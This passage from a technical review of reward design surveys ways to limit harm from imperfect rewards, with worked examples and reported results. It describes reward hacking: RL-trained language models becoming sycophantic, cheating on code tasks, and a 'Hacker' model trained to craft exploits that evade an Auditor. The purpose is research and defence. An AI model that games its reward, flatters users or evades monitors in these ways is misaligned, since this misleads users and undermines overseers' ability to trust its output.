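Testing a reward in a new environment can reveal how it works in situations the original environment lacked, such as heavy traffic in the case of REvolve's driving reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* suggests using programs to generate critical traffic scenarios, as a first step towards validating rewards with less manual work. A failure in a new environment still needs investigating, because the cause could be the agent's vision rather than its reward.

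The designer has to use the simulator's records to check quantities that nobody can see, such as the force with which a robot arm presses on a patient. Averaging these records over a run can hide a brief but dangerous force. BIRD's score for its care tasks is the share of steps on which the tool is in the right place and the contact force meets a condition. In a run of 1,000 steps, a violent push lasting one step lowers this score by at most 0.001. The designer should therefore also record the highest force in each run and compare it with a safety limit, such as those in the international specification for robots that work alongside people.

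## What limits the harm from a reward that is still imperfect?

A reward can pass every test in the previous section and still be wrong in a situation that nobody thought to try. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage, but most of the evidence for them comes from small simulated worlds or from language models trained against reward models. Very little comes from reward programs.

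### Treating the reward as evidence of intent

Ordinary training treats the reward as an exact statement of what its designer wants, even in situations the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it only as evidence of this. Designers tend to settle on a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, so their choice is good evidence of what they want there, but not of what they want in situations the environment didn't contain.

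In their example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The designer gives weights to these terrains and doesn't think of lava. The method then estimates the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, w is a candidate for the true list, and P(w) is how likely that candidate seemed beforehand. φ̃ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses in the training environment when it optimises w̃, so w·φ̃ scores that behaviour by the candidate weights. The constant β is higher for a more reliable designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, which stops the method from favouring weights that score all behaviour highly.

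Suppose two candidates differ only in the weight on lava, which is 0 in one and −10 in the other. The training environment has no lava, so lava's entry in φ̃ is zero and both candidates score the behaviour equally. Their relative probability therefore doesn't change, and the designer's failure to penalise lava doesn't count as evidence that lava is safe.

The robot then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step loses 1. The direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, so it earns 5 points if lava is harmless and −5 if lava takes away 10. A nine-step detour earns 1 point either way, so the robot takes the detour. Planning for the average reward could still send the robot through the lava. If lava were equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average value would be 0 and the direct route would have the higher average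 reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they received 50 raw numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target. The robot that used the method had a harder inference problem, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the labels with a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

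The method's main assumption fits evolutionary reward search well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes the designer approximately solves the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, which REvolve's search also tries to solve. The inference uses the behaviour that a reward produced in training, not the reward's formula. A backwards speed term like the one in REvolve's best driving reward would therefore do no harm if the car had still driven well in training.

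However, if a robot arm pressed too hard during the search and nobody noticed, the method would treat the pressing as intended. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the tests covered only weighted-sum rewards. Worst-case planning also avoids good surprises, so the robot would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it steers around lava.

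### Optimising less

Over-optimisation does its damage late in training, so stopping early can prevent it. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop from their geometric account of why progress turns into decline. Training stops at the first step where

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖

J is the policy's score on the proxy, and η lists how often the policy takes each action in each state. The left side is therefore the gain in proxy score per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, ‖R‖ is the size of the proxy reward and θ is the largest angle the designer thinks could separate it from the true reward.

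The delivery robot earns 1 point for each delivery and 1 for each lap, so ‖R‖ is √2. The true angle is 45°, which makes the threshold 1. While the robot is using up its idle time, it gains 1.41 points per unit of distance on the graph of deliveries and laps. After that, it can only swap one delivery for two laps, which gains 1 point over a distance of √5, or 0.45 per unit. This is below the threshold, so training stops at four deliveries and four laps.

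The table compares this with full training for three values of a lap, assuming that the designer knows the angle.

| Points per lap | Deliveries after full training | Deliveries with the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.49 | 6 | 4.6 |

The rule prevents a disaster when a lap is worth 0.51 points, but leaves the robot with 1.4 fewer deliveries when a lap is worth 0.49. It treats the two cases alike because the rewards are almost identical. The rule also depends on a correct value for θ. If a lap were worth 1 point and the designer thought the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.37. Training would continue past the turn, and the robot would end up with 12 laps and no deliveries.

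In Karwowski and colleagues' small artificial environments, the rule prevented the decline in every run, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Without the rule, a decline had occurred in only 19.3% of the experiments, so the rule often lost reward when there was no decline to prevent. That loss is worth accepting only when a decline would be much worse than mediocre performance. In a large environment, designers would also have to estimate η from rollouts, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy estimates.

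*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* contains the closest test on reward programs. One of its 30 design choices scores each reward by the highest fitness its policy reached at any point in training. This showed no clear benefit, so either the policies were not over-optimising much in those fairly short training runs or any over-optimisation did not show up in the benchmark's scores.

### Staying near trusted behaviour

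RLHF usually starts from a model that already behaves acceptably and penalises the new policy for moving away from it. As Wang and colleagues write it, training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the original policy and β is now the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

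Suppose an exploit scores 5 points more than an ordinary answer, and the original model produces it once in a million answers. With a penalty weight of β = 1, its odds can rise 148-fold, to about 1 in 6,700. With β = 0.25, they rise 485-million-fold, and the model uses the exploit almost every time. The penalty discourages all behaviour that was rare in the original model, including good behaviour, and leaves the reward's errors uncorrected.

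Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how much a KL penalty reduces both reward hacking and useful improvement in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One test was for sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. With Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty removed 41% of the sycophancy that RLHF had added, along with 26% of the gain in helpfulness. On programming tasks, it removed a larger share of the gain in problems solved (42%) than of the cheating (25%).

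*Correlated Proxies* argues that the usual penalty is wrong to compare the actions policies choose in each state, because a few unusual actions can lead to completely different states. For example, the car on the roundabout drives exactly like a trusted driver except that it never takes an exit. If a trusted driver stays on at half the exits, the car's KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, at each exit and zero everywhere else. With one exit every 20 steps, the average is only 0.03 per step.

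The paper instead penalises differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

Here μ is the new policy's share of time in each state and action, and μ₀ is the trusted policy's. Suppose the trusted policy spends 1% of its driving time on roundabouts and the new policy spends all of its time there. If we count roundabout driving as one state, the divergence is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99.

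Training then maximises the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²), σ is the standard deviation of the proxy during trusted driving, and r is its correlation with the true reward there. With r = 0.8, the penalty for circling is 0.6σ × √99, or about 6σ. Training therefore favours circling only if its average proxy reward per step exceeds that of ordinary driving by more than about 6σ.

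Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tested this with hand-written proxy rewards for traffic, pandemic response and insulin dosing, and with a reward model for a language model. In all four settings, penalising states led to higher true reward than penalising actions. The first three settings come closest to testing reward programs because their rewards were written as formulas, though not by a language model.

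Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this method gives only a weak guarantee in the worst case. They train the policy against the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. This produces a similar penalty on a slightly smaller quantity, but with a strength of √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy. At r = 0.8 the strength is 0.75, close to the earlier 0.6. At r = 0.1 it is 9.95 instead of 0.995, so a policy trained on a poor proxy has to stay much closer to trusted behaviour.

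In five simulated environments, their method achieved a better worst-case result than the earlier one, as expected, since it optimises the worst case. It also had a higher average reward over a large range of correlations, which is more informative. In one version, they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a designer can see which weights would hurt the policy most. That version would suit reward programs, most of which are weighted sums.

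Neither guarantee covers states that the trusted policy never visits, because the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount there. Both methods also require a good estimate of r, which is difficult to get without access to the true reward. The bigger problem for reward search is finding a trusted policy at all. A car can stay close to human driving, but a humanoid learning to walk starts with a policy that makes it fall over, so that policy can't serve as the trusted one.

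### Using several rewards

If one reward model makes a mistake, others trained separately may not, so averaging their scores should make the mistake smaller. How much smaller depends on how similar their errors are. If each of n models has an error of size e, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average is

e · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors leaves 45% of a single model's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 77% remains, and adding more models can't bring it below 71%. If all the models overrate long answers by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that bias.

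In Beigi and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging several reward models removed 53% of the added sycophancy but also 36% of the gain in helpfulness. On programming, it removed 31% of the cheating and only 11% of the gain in problems solved, a better trade-off than the KL penalty's. They also tested Adv-RM, which searches for answers on which reward models disagree and retrains the models on them. Beigi and colleagues suggest it misses many exploits because the reward models share the biases of their training data and so agree on the wrong score.

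An agent could train on the average of the five best reward programs in the population, but averaging won't remove errors that all five share. They may share errors because one language model wrote them all and the same judges selected them, watching from the same camera angle. If none of the five has a term for distance to other cars, for example, their average won't have one either. Using different language models, or judges with different information, would probably help more than adding programs from the same source.

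### Searching for exploits during training

Beigi and colleagues propose Adversarial Reward Auditing, a two-stage method for searching for ways to exploit a fixed reward model before the main training begins.

In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to write answers that earn a high reward. A small network called the Auditor learns to tell these answers from good ones, using the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score. The Hacker gets extra reward when the Auditor classifies its answer as good, so training keeps pushing it toward exploits that are harder to detect.

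Only some high-scoring answers are exploits, so the method picks suspicious ones for the Auditor to learn from. It measures how far an answer's score exceeds that of the answer people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. It then checks whether the answer's activations differ from the rejected answer's in the same direction as the preferred answer's do. A larger excess and a weaker directional match make an answer more suspicious. If the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4, the excess is 2. The suspicion score is then (1 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.2 for a directional match of 0.9 out of 1, and 1.6 for a match of 0.2.

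In the second stage, a new model trains on the original reward multiplied by Aᵞ, where A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. In one test, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits with equally high rewards. With γ = 2, a genuine answer with the average A keeps 79% of its reward, while an exploit with the average A keeps 4%.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

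| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Cheating on code (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| RLHF, no defence | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
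| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers already reduced both failures more than the other baselines in the table did, so much of the benefit comes from looking for exploits at all. Using the Auditor during training adds to that benefit. The method also barely reduced helpfulness, presumably because it penalises suspicious answers instead of every departure from the original model.

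Even so, the model cheated on 18.4% of the programming tasks, nearly five times as often as before RLHF. The Auditor also mainly detects the kinds of exploit it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting answers that were too long, but not much better than chance at detecting cheating on code. The Auditor cannot correct faults in human preferences, because it learns from the answers people preferred.

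Beigi and colleagues tested only reward models. A reward program has no internal activations for an Auditor to read, and multiplying a flagged run's reward by 0.05 could backfire, because a reward of −1 would rise to −0.05 and make the exploit more attractive. The Hacker is easier to transfer to reward programs. A designer could train a few extra agents on the winning program for much longer than usual, reward them for behaving differently from earlier agents, and have people watch the results.

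### Changing what the search selects for

The previous methods work in the inner loop, where the agent trains. Designers can also change the fitness function of the reward search so that rewards with harmful side effects don't survive.

The BIRD team suspect that this will become more important. Task descriptions usually state what to achieve but leave out most of how it should be done. The team hypothesise that, as search methods improve, language models will widen the gap between benchmark scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They did not test this, but their ratings show that the gap already exists, since no method they evaluated was consistently both successful and natural on the care and humanoid tasks.

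The easiest change is to ask for better behaviour in the prompt, but its effect is weak. DrEureka, an extension of Eureka for moving policies from simulation to real robots, prompts the language model to aim for stable, smooth motion. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, DrEureka's search still ranks candidate reward functions by the benchmark score. The search will therefore keep a reward function that doesn't reflect the instruction if its policy scores higher.

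Including a physical measurement in the fitness can limit harm more effectively, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose one policy scratches a patient's itch in 85% of trials with a peak force of 3 kilonewtons, and another does so in 80% with a peak force of 0.04 kilonewtons. If the fitness is the success rate minus 0.1 per kilonewton, the policies score 0.55 and 0.80, so the gentler one is preferred. If the penalty is only 0.01 per kilonewton, they score 0.82 and 0.80, and the dangerous policy ranks higher.

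A fixed limit on force removes the need to choose a weight. The search would discard every policy that ever exceeds a safe force and let people choose among the rest. *Correlated Proxies* objects to constraints because they shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying limits. That trade seems worthwhile for force, because safety limits for it have been published, while nobody has published the right weight for pain relative to itching. Early in a search, though, every policy may break the limit, so the search would have to rank policies by how close they come to meeting it. A limit also covers only what the simulator measures. If the simulator records force only at the tool, a policy that makes the arm lean on the patient with its elbow would still pass.

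Sometimes the missing measurement is already available. The BIRD policy that pressed too hard on the patient's arm scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences. Including that reward in the fitness would have lowered the policy's score without any new human work.

No sensor measures naturalness, so people have to judge it. The Eureka running experiment and the ICPL jumping experiment tested this on a small scale by having people guide the search over reward programs, and in both, most viewers preferred the human-guided result. But naturalness would be a much noisier fitness score for robot arms than for humanoids. In the BIRD study, raters were highly confident about naturalness in every humanoid clip, but in only 60% of the clips of an arm moving objects and 47% of the clips of an arm caring for a patient.

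### Asking people again

Human judgements go out of date as behaviour changes. Comparisons between cars that mostly crash contain little information about which of two competent cars is better. REvolve collects new comparisons in every generation to address this. A fixed reward model, or a filter built on old preferences, has to extrapolate from old behaviour to new.

New judgements are most useful where the more cautious methods would hold back. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key, since a robot that is unsure about lava could ask instead of taking a long detour. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could show when training needs more information about the true reward, though they mostly leave this to future work.

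When the delivery robot's training reaches the stopping point, the designer would only need to say whether one delivery is worth more than two laps. If it is, training can safely continue to six deliveries, whether the written value of a lap was 0.49 or 0.51. A reward search could get similar answers by showing people pairs of policies that its best reward programs rank differently.

New judgements can still miss what earlier ones missed. As part of an untested hypothesis about reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other until they settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This could happen unintentionally in a search like REvolve's, because after several generations every surviving policy looks good from the usual camera. Changing the camera angle between generations, or showing the contact force next to the video, would give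 judges a chance to reject policies that earlier judges could not tell apart.
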